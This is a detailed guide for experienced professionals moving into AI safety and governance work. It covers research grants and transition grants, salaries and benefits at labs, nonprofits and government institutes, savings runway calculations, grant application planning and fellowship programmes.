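The fading effect matters less in AI safety than it would in other fields. A medical funder that wants a scientist to spend a career on brain tumours will be disappointed if the change lasts only five years. Someone who expects the crucial decisions about AI to come within five years may find that long enough. If those decisions come later, a three-year grant might bring in a group that drifts back to its old subject just as its members have become useful.

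### Funding for people who already have a post

Myers was surprised that hardly any major funder would pay scientists just to change their laboratories' focus, since grants nearly always pay for results. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is now a partial exception. It offers support to, for example, a professor in machine learning, theoretical computer science or another technical field who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore safety or governance. The professor needs a plan but does not have to promise a discovery. This removes the pressure to publish during the first year, when a newcomer is most likely to choose a bad question.

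The Polymath awards from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, give recently tenured professors up to $2.5 million over five years to work outside their usual discipline. The awards are few and not specifically for AI safety, but they last longer than a sabbatical and can pay for students and staff.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, suits professors who already know what they want to study. Schmidt Sciences was one of the original backers, and the total available had risen to £27 million by the time UK AISI announced the first 60 grants. Individual grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI, and cover fields including cognitive science, information theory and cryptography. A £1 million grant is well under half of what Myers's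 scientists would have wanted, but it would still pay for several postdocs, who can work on alignment while the professor's existing students finish their theses.

Some recipients also get computing power and expert advice, which may be worth more to a theorist than the money. Many universities cannot provide enough computing for experiments on large models, and an adviser can steer a newcomer away from a question that others have already tried. Professors who value their independence will want to know that OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division are also backers. The AI Security Institute selects the projects through its own process, and OpenAI says that its contribution does not influence the choice.

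Funders had noticed well before these schemes existed that money does not supply every skill a new kind of research requires. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, provided $250,000 for Professor Philip Thomas to employ a software developer for a year. Thomas works on "Seldonian" algorithms, machine-learning methods designed to respect user-set limits on unsafe or unfair behaviour. The developer would turn them into a library that others could easily use.

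Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, liked the general approach more than the existing algorithms. His main doubt was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring or managing research engineers and so might find it hard to turn the money into working software, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021*. Hubinger and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that received the grant, therefore gave him some help with management.

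The doubt applies to many senior academics. They have supervised doctoral students, who are learning to do research and need a thesis, whereas an engineer on a one-year contract needs a specification, quick decisions and someone who can tell whether the code is good. A professor moving from theory into experimental AI safety may need an engineer more than another postdoc, and can reduce the risk by asking an experienced engineer to help with the interviews and review the work each month. In this case the arrangement seems to have worked, since the library came out as the Seldonian Toolkit.

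## What the move costs in pay and security

A professor who wins a grant to switch research fields normally keeps drawing a salary. Most other people have to change employers, and their pay can rise or fall depending on what they earned before and who hires them.

### What employers offer

Employers' own advertisements are the best guide to current pay. Useful examples for engineers are Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, updated August 2026), METR's advertisement for a cloud engineering job, and *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In policy, LawAI has published its salary ranges, as has the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers the same kind of fixed-term research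 post as universities.

| Employer | Post | Advertised salary | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (frontier lab) | Engineer, at least four years' experience | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares in the company |
| METR (technical nonprofit) | Cloud engineer, at least eight years' experience | $285,548–$428,581 | No shares |
| IAPS (policy nonprofit) | Senior researcher | $101,000–$200,000 | One-year contract that may become permanent |
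| LawAI (legal policy nonprofit) | Senior research fellow | $121,000–$154,000 | Permanent |
| AISI (government institute) | Senior software engineer | £65,000–£145,000 | Large pension contribution |
| The Alan Turing Institute (research institute) | Senior research associate | £57,000–£58,482 | Fixed-term contract |

Pay varies as much among nonprofits as it does between nonprofits and labs. The lowest salary METR offers is over 40 per cent higher than the highest at IAPS, and METR describes its base pay as "competitive with top AI labs". Not all technical nonprofits can match that. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco was offering a senior research engineer $170,000 to $230,000, according to Jobera, a website that republishes job advertisements. Pay varies less among labs. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), an advertisement reproduced on an investor's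 job board, offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus shares.

A lab may pay an engineer more than their current job at a large technology company. METR aims to match technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, but only on salary. Senior engineers at those companies also receive shares, so they would probably earn less overall at METR.

Lawyers can lose much more. In late 2023 Cravath, a New York firm whose pay scale other large firms copy, set the salary of its most senior associates at $435,000 before bonuses. An associate on that salary who became a senior research fellow at LawAI would take a pay cut of about two-thirds. A lawyer at a legal aid charity could well get a pay rise by taking the same job.

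Officials and academics may earn more by moving, especially if they have technical skills. Deputy directors, the lowest rank of Britain's senior civil service, earned between £76,000 and £117,800 in 2024–25. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can pay an engineer £145,000, of which £76,475 is base salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". AISI describes the allowance as a feature of its technical posts, so a policy official may not get it. A senior research associate with the right engineering skills could go from about £58,000 at the Turing Institute to at least £85,000 at AISI's fourth level.

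### What a salary comparison leaves out

Technology companies give employees shares in instalments, usually over several years, and people who leave lose whatever they have not yet received. An engineer who is due $120,000 of shares in March gives that up by resigning in February. Labs offer shares too. Anthropic's job listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes them on top of a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, but does not state their value.

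Pensions can matter nearly as much. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £22,200 a year for someone on £145,000. LawAI contributes up to 4 per cent, or at most about $6,200 for its best-paid senior fellows. METR matches what employees save, up to 8 per cent of their salary.

Americans usually get health insurance through their employer. METR provides medical, dental and vision cover, and LawAI insures staff who live in countries without a national health service. Someone who leaves a job to live on a grant has to buy their own insurance, unless a partner's employer covers the family.

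For people working abroad, visa rules may prevent the move before pay becomes a concern. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally gives its holders up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ends, so they cannot simply resign and spend nine months studying. Foreign lawyers and managers have fewer choices than foreign engineers. As a nonprofit, METR can sponsor H-1B visas without going through the annual lottery, but it expects to do so for non-technical staff only in exceptional cases. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for most technical posts, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some technical posts are also closed to foreigners, including one in AISI's chemical and biological team, which is open only to UK nationals, who should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

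Location changes what a salary is worth. METR's technical staff work from its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and new staff get a stipend towards the move. LawAI's fellows work from home, so a family in a cheaper city could be better off on $140,000 from LawAI than on $180,000 in Berkeley. IAPS also hires remotely in most countries, but pays 10 per cent more in Washington and San Francisco because it values meetings with officials and companies.

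The length of a contract can affect benefits as well as job security. Senior researchers at IAPS start on one-year contracts unless they negotiate better terms, and only permanent staff get its parental leave of up to six to nine months, part of it unpaid. IAPS's *Policy Director* offers a permanent job at $141,000 to $180,000, which a parent might reasonably prefer to a one-year contract at $190,000.

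Even a permanent job at a nonprofit depends on donors, and AI safety has few large ones. In a guide to AI safety jobs for people Meta had laid off, Jen, a former Google employee, put the field's funding at $50 million. A reader replied that Coefficient Giving alone had made $140 million in technical safety grants in 2025. The reader thought total funding might exceed $1 billion, but this included AISI's budget and what labs spend on their own staff, and most nonprofits can't draw on either.

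When one donor supports many employers, they may all have to cut jobs at once, leaving a person who loses a post with few others to apply for. The collapse of FTX showed how suddenly a big donor can disappear. Applicants can ask a nonprofit how many months it could operate on the money it has and what share of its income comes from its largest funder.

### How long the money lasts

Anyone who resigns before finding the next job needs to work out how long the household can last. This is its runway:

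runway in months = savings / (monthly spending − monthly income after tax)

"Savings" here means money the household is willing and able to spend, so it excludes pensions and any emergency reserve. Suppose a couple spends $10,000 a month, one partner brings home $3,000, and they have $70,000 in savings. If the other partner resigns, they will be short $7,000 a month, which gives them a runway of ten months. If the resignation also ends the family's health insurance and new cover costs $2,000 a month, the runway falls to less than eight months.

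A grant that pays $5,000 a month after tax would reduce the original monthly shortfall to $2,000. The formula then gives 35 months, which is misleading because the grant lasts only nine. By the time it ended, the couple would have spent $18,000 of their savings, and the remaining $52,000 would last just over seven more months. They would have about 16 months in total, part of which has to cover the job search. One senior professional interviewed in 2026 spent eight months in a single hiring process for a job managing a small team.

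### Three years of pay

The cost of the move also depends on what happens after the grant. Suppose an engineer on $300,000 a year spends nine months on a grant of $63,000, then takes a nonprofit job at $180,000 a year. Over three years, the engineer earns $468,000 before tax ($63,000 + 2.25 × $180,000), compared with $900,000 in the old job.

The engineer loses $432,000, of which $162,000 comes from the nine months on the grant and $270,000 from the lower salary afterwards. The choice of employer therefore matters more than the size of the grant. If METR hired the engineer at $300,000, the loss would be only $162,000. At $372,000, which is within the advertised ranges at both METR and Anthropic, the engineer would break even over the three years. If the search took another six months without income and ended in the $180,000 job, the engineer's three-year earnings would fall to $378,000.

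Tax would narrow these gaps, because higher earnings are taxed at higher rates, but lost shares would widen them. The comparison also assumes the old job would have lasted three years. For the people Jen was writing to, it had already ended, so they should compare an AI safety job with the next job they could realistically get. Jen advised them to apply for both kinds of job at the same time.

A British civil servant on £70,000 who spends nine months on a grant of £45,000 earns £7,500 less than usual over that period. If the official then joins a London nonprofit at £105,000, the higher salary makes up the loss within three months. But if the civil service contributes 28.97 per cent of salary to the official's pension and the nonprofit contributes 4 per cent, the difference cancels most of the gain.

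| Person, over three years | Stays | Moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, pay only | $900,000 | $468,000 | −$432,000 |
| Civil servant, pay only | £210,000 | £281,250 | +£71,250 |
| Civil servant, pay and employer's pension contributions | £270,837 | £290,700 | +£19,863 |

An employer's contribution only roughly measures what a pension is worth, and an official who joined AISI could stay in the civil service scheme. Still, the official's apparent pay rise of a third shrinks to about 7 per cent, and six more months without income would turn it into a loss.

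### Cameron Holmes's move from finance

Cameron Holmes kept his old job until he had a new one, so he didn't need savings to cover a gap in pay. He had studied aerospace engineering, failed to find work in Britain's small space industry, and gone into financial technology in London. In *About my Job*, he describes ten years as a technical product manager, building benchmarking and analytics platforms. By the end he was a director of product management, according to his forum profile, *Cameron Holmes*.

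Holmes had been giving to global health charities since about 2015. During the pandemic he came across people in effective altruism who were discussing biological risks, and his reading led him to AI. He started going to meetups in London and thinking about changing career, but he had two young daughters and a full-time job.

The search took 18 months. Holmes got advice from 80,000 Hours, attended a conference in London and took BlueDot's alignment course in the evenings, completing a technical project for it. He made ten applications and got no interviews. He said the search felt like a marathon and that finding the time was the hardest part. His wife was not especially interested in effective altruism, but she knew how much the move mattered to him and supported it.

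Holmes and his partner decided in advance how much income their family needed. He could then accept a substantial pay cut as long as the salary stayed above that minimum. They also wanted stability, so he ruled out short-term posts and anything that depended on a grant. In January 2025 he started as a research manager at MATS, helping fellows plan their projects and meet their goals. He had helped run an internship programme shortly before he left finance, and the similarity gave him confidence that the new job would suit him.

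Some months later Holmes said he was much happier. He also had more free time, because he now did AI safety work during the workday instead of after it. MATS later made him a senior research manager, responsible for other managers as well as fellows. He has since moved to AISI, where he manages research for its alignment team.

Neither of Holmes's salaries is public. In October 2026, MATS advertised a research manager job in London at £85,000 to £130,000, or up to £150,000 for an exceptional candidate who could start at the senior level. A product director earning £160,000 would lose at least £30,000 a year by starting below the senior level, while a university researcher might nearly double their pay.

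Holmes and his wife began with what the family needed, which is more useful than choosing a percentage of pay to give up. A 40 per cent cut may be easy for a couple with no mortgage, while 10 per cent is too much for a family that already spends everything it earns. Setting a minimum also saves time, because an applicant with a rule like his who saw the one-year contract at IAPS would either not apply or ask at the start for a permanent post, which IAPS says it may grant to exceptional candidates.

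Holmes kept his job while he searched, which protected his family's income but took up his evenings for a year and a half. A single parent could not easily have done the same. He also searched before the pace of AI progress in 2026 gave people more reason to hurry. Someone who thinks the next few years matter most might prefer to live on savings and search full-time for six months, if the household can afford it.

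### Who can afford to work unpaid

Many people do a lot of unpaid work before an AI safety organisation hires them. Most of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had put hundreds of hours into courses, applications, conferences and mentoring programmes. One built evaluation tools for free at night and at weekends. Another offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in.

The interviewers concluded that unpaid and poorly paid entry work favours people with savings, a supportive household or independent wealth. Three of the professionals said they could afford the attempt but knew others who could not. Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Seven had come to feel that they could not sustain the attempt, though money was not always the reason. Such a sample would leave out people who could not afford to try, who probably include many sole earners, single parents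 and people who support elderly relatives.

Some in the field nevertheless see volunteering as a good way in. Another reader of Jen's guide, whose organisation had recently turned down strong candidates, pointed out that independent researchers had built good evaluations in their spare time. The reader argued that if more people volunteered, useful work would get done now and the field would have people it could hire when more money arrived. The reader thought that getting a job had so far required either exceptional talent or exceptional passion and persistence.

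If passion matters a great deal, low pay might help employers find it. Any applicant can say in an interview that they are worried about AI, but someone who gives up half their income has shown that they care about more than money. High salaries may attract applicants who would be just as happy working on something else. A nonprofit that pays less can also hire more people.

Some people can afford to accept a salary that others can't. Suppose two lawyers apply for a job that pays £50,000. One has paid off the mortgage and is married to someone who earns £150,000. The other is bringing up two children alone and needs £65,000. The married lawyer might accept out of mild curiosity, while the single parent has to refuse, however strongly they feel about AI risk. The employer could easily mistake the married lawyer's ability to afford the job for commitment.

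A pay cut is a fairer test if the salary still covers ordinary household costs. Holmes accepted a substantial cut but needed a steady income, so he would have passed that test and failed one that required six months of unpaid work. The test is still unequal, because a moderate salary of £90,000 is a cut for a banker and a rise for most lecturers.

Employers have other ways to judge commitment. They can ask what an applicant has read or built, which other jobs they turned down, and why. METR pays close to what the labs do and still looks for people who share its mission. Nobody has measured whether nonprofits that pay more end up with less committed staff, so slightly lower pay may help select for commitment. The case for using unpaid work as a filter is much weaker, because it directly excludes people who can't afford to work for free. Some organisations pay applicants for their time. LawAI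 pays people who complete its work trial, partly so that a lack of money does not stop them from applying.

### When high pay affects judgment

Lab salaries raise the opposite worry, that money will persuade people to take jobs they would otherwise turn down. Someone who joins a lab's safety team to reduce the risk of extinction has to believe that the work does more good than the lab does harm. Thoughtful people disagree about whether it does, and an extra $150,000 a year gives a candidate a strong motive to believe so.

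Jay Bailey, the engineer who moved from interpretability to evaluations, was unsure whether such jobs were a good idea. He suspected that the money affected him less than it affected most people, but also that most people who join labs think the same. While applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier company, he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a lab, he would give away everything he earned above what a less lucrative job would pay.

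Bailey's gut interest in the lab job fell almost as soon as he made the pledge, even though he had no offer, didn't know the salary, and already lived well below his means. He could detect the money's influence only by comparing how he felt about the job with and without the pledge. He now recommends the same pledge to anyone thinking of joining a frontier company to reduce extinction risk. He has also given people permission to ask him, even in front of others, whether he is keeping it.

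Bailey thinks people should give away everything above a certain income only where the extra money might reward them for doing harm. He doesn't recommend this generally, because it removes the reason to earn more. He gives the comparison of an animal advocate who triples their salary by joining a meat producer to lobby for better practices from the inside. The move might help animals, but the advocate should be suspicious of the argument for it because they would earn so much more by accepting it.

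This is one person's report of his own feelings, and he made the pledge before he had anything to give up. The test is still easy to repeat. An applicant can make the same pledge to a friend, wait a few days and see whether the lab's safety work still seems as important.

The size of the pledge depends on what the person would otherwise earn. Somebody who could earn $180,000 at a nonprofit would give away $170,000 of a $350,000 lab salary, before tax. If the alternative were the lowest salary in METR's advertisement, they would give away only about $64,000. It makes sense to agree on the alternative salary with someone else before the lab makes an offer, because it is tempting to set it too high. The agreement should cover shares too, because they may end up being worth more than the salary.

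A pledge to give away surplus salary addresses a financial pressure that grows after a person joins a lab. People who take on a mortgage that only a lab salary can pay will find it hard to resign over a safety decision. If they have given away the surplus from the start, their household can already live on what another employer would pay. The pledge doesn't affect other influences, such as the prestige of working at a leading lab and the opinions of colleagues.

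## Transition grants and how to apply for them

People who cannot afford several months without pay can sometimes get a transition grant, which pays them to work full-time for a limited period on moving into AI safety. This gives them time for things that are hard to fit around a job, such as writing a first piece of research, trying out a new kind of work and meeting possible employers.

A transition grant funds people without employing them. The agreement for BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* rules out any employment or contractor relationship. Grantees therefore get no employer pension contributions and have to find out what tax they owe. They also write their own plan and budget, whereas a fellowship pays a stipend, sets the dates and provides a supervisor.

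Project funding pays for a particular piece of work, whether or not the person doing it is changing careers. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is open to individuals who want to run training, events or podcasts, even part-time. A lawyer could apply for this funding to run a course on AI liability while still practising law.

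### BlueDot's grants

BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in about two weeks. By November 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. It no longer expects applicants to come from its own network of course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members, as it did in April.

Grantees must work full-time on their career change and cannot hold even a part-time job. Each week they send BlueDot a short update on what they have produced, what they have learned and which decisions they face. They also talk regularly to a BlueDot contact about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and they write a short report at the end. The weekly updates are a sensible precaution, though someone who has run a department may find them irritating. The software developer who spent months too long on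 one ambitious project might have stopped sooner if someone had asked about it every week.

A grantee who takes a full-time job has to return whatever money is left. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, because it thinks most people have more direct routes. It also cannot send money to 23 countries, including China, India and Russia.

### Other funders

Coefficient Giving pays for a wider range of activities, including degrees, unpaid internships and professional certificates. It started the programme for people early in their careers but now accepts applicants at any career stage and from any country. One of its examples is an experienced management consultant who spends three months exploring the field and applying for jobs. Applicants are eligible only if they cannot get enough money elsewhere, or can get it only with serious restrictions. In May 2026 Coefficient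 Giving began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot, which it expected to do for several weeks. If they still assess applications jointly, applying to both improves a person's chances less than two independent applications would.

The Long-Term Future Fund, another well-known source of small grants, closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of the fund's managers, explains that the managers wanted to do other work and that some of their favourite grants, including some to individuals, had been legally complicated for the charity that housed the fund.

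EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has new staff and started with about $1 million. That would pay for only six or seven grants at the top of its usual range, although the fund is trying to raise much more. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply and the fund supports training, but its main purpose is to start new projects. A career-changer with a project in mind probably has a better chance there than one who wants time to explore.

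| Programme | Size of grant | Who can apply | Time to a decision | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | People ready to work full-time on the move, outside 23 countries | About two weeks | Open |
| Coefficient Giving's career funding | No published range | Any career stage and any country, if other funding is insufficient | About six weeks | Open |
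| Long-Term Future Fund | A little over $40,000 on average | Individuals and organisations | About six weeks from the deadline, in early 2025 | Closed |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | Individuals and organisations with early-stage work | No promise yet; slower in the first months | Open |

The old fund's managers planned to distribute most of their last $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that is expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. Donors who choose the same project share the cost. Individuals are eligible, but later rounds will happen only about every three months, which is slow for someone waiting for a grant before resigning.

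Funders can also fail. After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy set aside $753,162 for people who were relying on FTX's charitable fund to pay for their career changes. Applicants should therefore get a signed agreement with payment dates before they give notice at work.

### Preparing an application

BlueDot's form takes about 45 minutes once the material is ready. Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each (half the previous limit), a half-page budget, and a two-page CV. The word limits leave no room for a general account of why AI is dangerous. One earlier grant recipient spent longer than the suggested one or two hours on the application and later thought much of the editing had been unnecessary.

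BlueDot accepts uncertainty about which path to take, provided the applicant has a serious hypothesis and a way to test it. For example, a lawyer who has spent 12 years on product-liability cases might want six months to find out whether to aim for legal research on AI or a job as counsel to an AI safety nonprofit.

The lawyer starts with recent evidence, because BlueDot looks for concrete action and not only an intention to enter the field. In the past few months the lawyer has taken an introductory course in the evenings, published an article on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, and spoken to several people who work on AI law.

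Choosing a work sample is harder, because much of a lawyer's best work is confidential. A public court filing would show how the lawyer reasons, and the article would show some knowledge of AI. BlueDot prefers work on AI safety but considers comparable work from other fields. It also wants to know how the plan could reduce catastrophic risk, and the lawyer can point to the effect of liability on how careful developers are.

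In the April version of its terms, BlueDot warned applicants against spending "six months alone with a laptop", so both of the lawyer's milestone tests depend on other people.

In the first two months, the lawyer writes a memo on a question someone already needs answered, such as whether a state's product-liability law covers harm done by AI agents. The lawyer sends it to six people who work on AI law. The test succeeds if at least two of them use the memo or offer further work. Praise doesn't count, because most people will thank the writer for a free memo.

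In months three and four, the lawyer drafts an agreement for a small nonprofit that has no lawyer. The agreement would give an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model. This test succeeds if the nonprofit uses the draft or asks for more help.

The budget covers a single person with one child, and all the figures are invented.

| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Housing and utilities | $3,000 |
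| Food, childcare, transport and other living costs | $2,200 |
| Health insurance | $800 |
| Money set aside for tax | $1,500 |
| Travel, conferences and AI tools | $500 |
| Total | $8,000 |

Six months at this rate comes to $48,000, which is below BlueDot's average grant. The lawyer also has $24,000 in savings and doesn't spend any of it while the grant lasts.

Finally, the lawyer explains what the money would change. BlueDot wants to know whether a grant would make the move faster, more ambitious or more likely, though the move does not have to be impossible without one. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours. At ten hours a week in the evenings, the memo alone would take eight months. The second test might never happen, because the law firm's conflict-of-interest rules could prevent the lawyer from advising anyone else.

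Six months of funding is a reasonable request. Jim Chapman, an urban planning consultant who had last applied for a job in 1994, was 57 when he began looking for work on existential risk in 2023. He recounts in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* that by the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, meetings with about 140 people and 21 applications. That is just over four months of work at 40 hours a week.

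After the lawyer applies, BlueDot checks whether another of its grants would suit the request better. It may then read the work sample, consult an expert or contact a reference, and it interviews some applicants before agreeing on an amount.

### The lawyer's decision after four months

By the end of month four, the lawyer has spent $32,000 of the grant and has $16,000 left. If only the memo succeeded, the lawyer spends the last two months applying for research posts and fellowships. If only the agreement succeeded, counsel posts are the better choice. If both did, the lawyer can pursue the kind of work that led to more requests.

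After the grant ends, the household would have no grant tax or work travel to pay for and would spend $6,000 a month, so the savings would last four months. That gives the lawyer six months from the decision point to find a job. Since a single hiring process can last eight months, the lawyer should apply for any good vacancy from the first month rather than wait for the test results.

If neither test has succeeded, the lawyer tells BlueDot and starts looking for another job in ordinary legal practice. The lawyer would probably have to return the remaining $16,000, so the savings need to cover the job search. An applicant who plans to spend both the grant and their savings on the attempt will have nothing to live on if it fails.

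### What happened to earlier grantees

No funder appears to have published a study tracking everyone it paid to change career. BlueDot was still designing the selection process for its programme, then called *The Bridge*, in March 2026, so hardly any of its grantees can have a long record yet. It collects final reports and may ask for a follow-up later, so it should eventually be able to report how many found relevant work, but it had not published a review on its blog by mid-November.

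Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $6.7 million in career grants to individuals between 2022 and 2024. It publishes the stories of four successful grantees but not overall results.

One of them, Cecil Abungu, worked on constitutional law before his first grant in 2020. It paid for a year in AI governance, which he split between the organisation that became LawAI and a research centre at Cambridge. A second grant supports his doctorate on law and AI. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, used her grant for a master's degree and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman, a chemical engineer, had four months of part-time study and internships, and went on to work at the research group Epoch AI.

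Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, planned to work through introductory projects in technical AI safety. He dropped the plan when the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio offered him an internship, which led to a permanent job. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Mainly speeding up a career change is a smaller effect than causing one, but it could still be worth the money if the next few years matter most.

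The four stories show that people, including a lawyer, can use these grants well. They cannot show how often that happens, because Coefficient Giving chose the stories and does not describe the grantees who went back to their old jobs.

Outside evaluators have not filled the gap. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had assessed the Long-Term Future Fund, but in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* it decided it could not rely on that assessment for the successor, which has a new team and a different scope. Coefficient Giving estimates the social benefit of its recent grants to careers organisations at about $5,500 per dollar. It calls the numbers early and uncertain, and they do not cover grants to individuals.

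A good evaluation would compare grantees with applicants who only just missed out, much as Myers did for medical research grants. A year later, the funder would ask both groups what work they were doing. If 60 per cent of grantees had found relevant jobs, but 50 per cent of the near misses had too, the grants would have made much less difference than the first figure suggests.

### Criticisms of the grants

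Applicants complain that they cannot see how funders choose. On stepping down, a chair of the Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how it operated. BlueDot publishes how many grants it has made but not how many people applied, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rate. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new fund, with examples of what it supported and why, and has asked people to judge the fund by them. It expects to publish the first before the end of 2026. The reports will be more useful to applicants if they also describe typical reasons for rejection.

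Funders also want evidence of work that applicants may not have time to do without a grant. This is hardest on people who cannot afford to work unpaid. BlueDot addresses this by letting people apply without a work sample and cite achievements from their old profession.

BlueDot also has a smaller scheme, *Rapid Grants*, which provides up to $20,000 for time, living costs or research expenses. The application form takes 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. The lawyer could ask for $4,000 to take two weeks of unpaid leave and draft the article. But BlueDot has made 1,359 of these grants for a total of $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, so most are too small to replace much of a professional salary. People already active in BlueDot's community are also more likely to get one.

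The most serious complaint is that a grant can end with no job. Funders can accept this risk more easily than grantees, who each have only one career. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, which is reasonable for a funder making dozens of them. BlueDot tries to limit the harm by asking for plans that would produce something useful even if the original path fails, and by reviewing those plans as the work proceeds.

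Funders also disagree about what is holding the field back. While designing its grants, BlueDot wrote that the biggest bottleneck was getting the right people to commit fully. EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of ways to develop people but too few organisations to employ them, so it puts more emphasis on founders. A job that attracts 670 applicants fits EA Funds' view better. If EA Funds is right, more transition grants will mostly add well-prepared people who compete for the same jobs until new organisations can hire them. The lawyer could check this before applying by counting the suitable legal jobs advertised in the past six months.

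## Programmes for experienced entrants and their results

A transition grant pays for time, but recipients still have to find advice, contacts and someone to check their work. Various programmes provide these. Some take a few hours a week and let people keep their jobs, while others require several months in Berkeley or London. Many publish the share of participants who found relevant work, but they use different definitions and rarely report results for experienced people separately from those for recent graduates.

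### Advice for people who keep their jobs

Successif gives free one-to-one advice to mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on AI risk. When it started in 2022, it covered several causes and generally looked for five years' work experience, in one career or several, not counting a PhD. Advisers help people compare options, decide what to learn and cope with rejection. One advisee set a monthly target of five rejected applications and five unanswered LinkedIn messages. Another volunteered for four organisations that had not advertised for help. The work ranged from one two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months, and led to a seat on an AI safety organisation's advisory board.

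The advisers have also noticed that some people keep studying because it feels safer than applying for jobs. They recommend building a portfolio of useful work instead.

High Impact Professionals' free six-week course, described in *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program* (2026), is more structured. It is for mid-career and senior people who share the aims of effective altruism but don't yet work for an employer the organisers consider high-impact. Each week, participants spend two to three hours reading and working on a career plan, and an hour and a half in an online group, where they present their plans and obstacles and get detailed feedback. The total is less than 30 hours, excluding one-to-one meetings. *Learnings from running programs for busy people* explains that the organisers deliberately do not ask anyone to resign in the first week. The course covers every cause,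 so someone who joins because of AI may end up considering jobs in other fields, such as malaria prevention.

Other advice services for experienced people include SteadRise and Consultants for Impact. But Lateral Workshop's organisers found that professionals had few clear steps to take after an introductory course. They described the route for an operations specialist as a BlueDot course, then "get hired, somehow".

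### Meeting the field in a weekend

Lateral Workshop was an attempt to fill this gap. Its organisers scheduled three days of talks, small discussions and private meetings with people who work in AI safety, to be held in Berkeley in September 2026, and offered to pay for travel, meals and accommodation. Applicants needed to be visibly good at their current job and to know enough about AI safety to explain what worried them. The organisers also planned online sessions and regular check-ins to keep participants involved after they returned to work.

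One reason for the workshop was that AI safety is a small field whose employers look for similar things, so a candidate whom one organisation turns down for lack of contacts will probably be turned down by others for the same reason. A weekend of introductions could help with several applications at once. It is too soon to judge Lateral by the number of people who changed jobs.

Praxis, a two-day event, recruited its participants directly. Its organisers searched a decade of debating results for the most successful competitors, invited them and sent them some reading. Speakers from the field then gave talks and led discussions, and the organisers have since been helping interested participants with their applications. Both events came out of the Generator Residency, a programme that trains generalists for AI safety.

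The evidence that short events change careers comes mostly from people who were young at the time. Lateral's organisers quote several who credit a retreat or workshop with drawing them into AI safety. One of them, Jacob, estimates that a student retreat got him involved three months earlier than he otherwise would have been. A 45-year-old with a mortgage may be less likely to change careers after such an event. But professionals have no equivalent of the university groups where students can learn about the field and make friends in it, so a weekend event might matter more to them.

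### Technical training and paid fellowships

ARENA, the machine-learning bootcamp, held a five-week course in London in May and June 2026. Participants worked full-time on language models and the skills needed for alignment experiments, with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. ARENA tested applicants' coding before admitting them, and paid for participants' accommodation, food and travel. The course would be of little use to a lawyer or manager, but an engineer could attend by combining holiday with a few weeks of unpaid leave.

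Fellowships provide supervision as well as training, and pay varies widely among the main ones. MATS raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for the round that starts in January 2027 and is offering the same for the following summer. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety organisations, publishes the pay figures for Astra in *Astra Fellowship*. Anthropic pays its fellows by the week.

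| Fellowship | Length | Total stipend | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing, meals and travel | About $77,000 |
| Astra, 2026 | Five months | $42,000 | About $101,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Four months | About $65,000 | About $200,000 |

Secondary sources often give old stipend figures. MATS paid $5,000 a month as recently as autumn 2026, and Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs* lists Anthropic's stipend as $2,100 a week, but it is now $3,850.

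A MATS fellow works on a project with a mentor, with help from a research manager, and can then apply for a further six to 12 months at $7,680 a month. More than 80 per cent of those who apply for the extension get it. Applicants to the fellowship write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those on the empirical track may also have to do three to five hours of coding. For the January round, MATS encouraged policy professionals to apply if they had worked on national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity, nuclear policy or relations between the United States and China.

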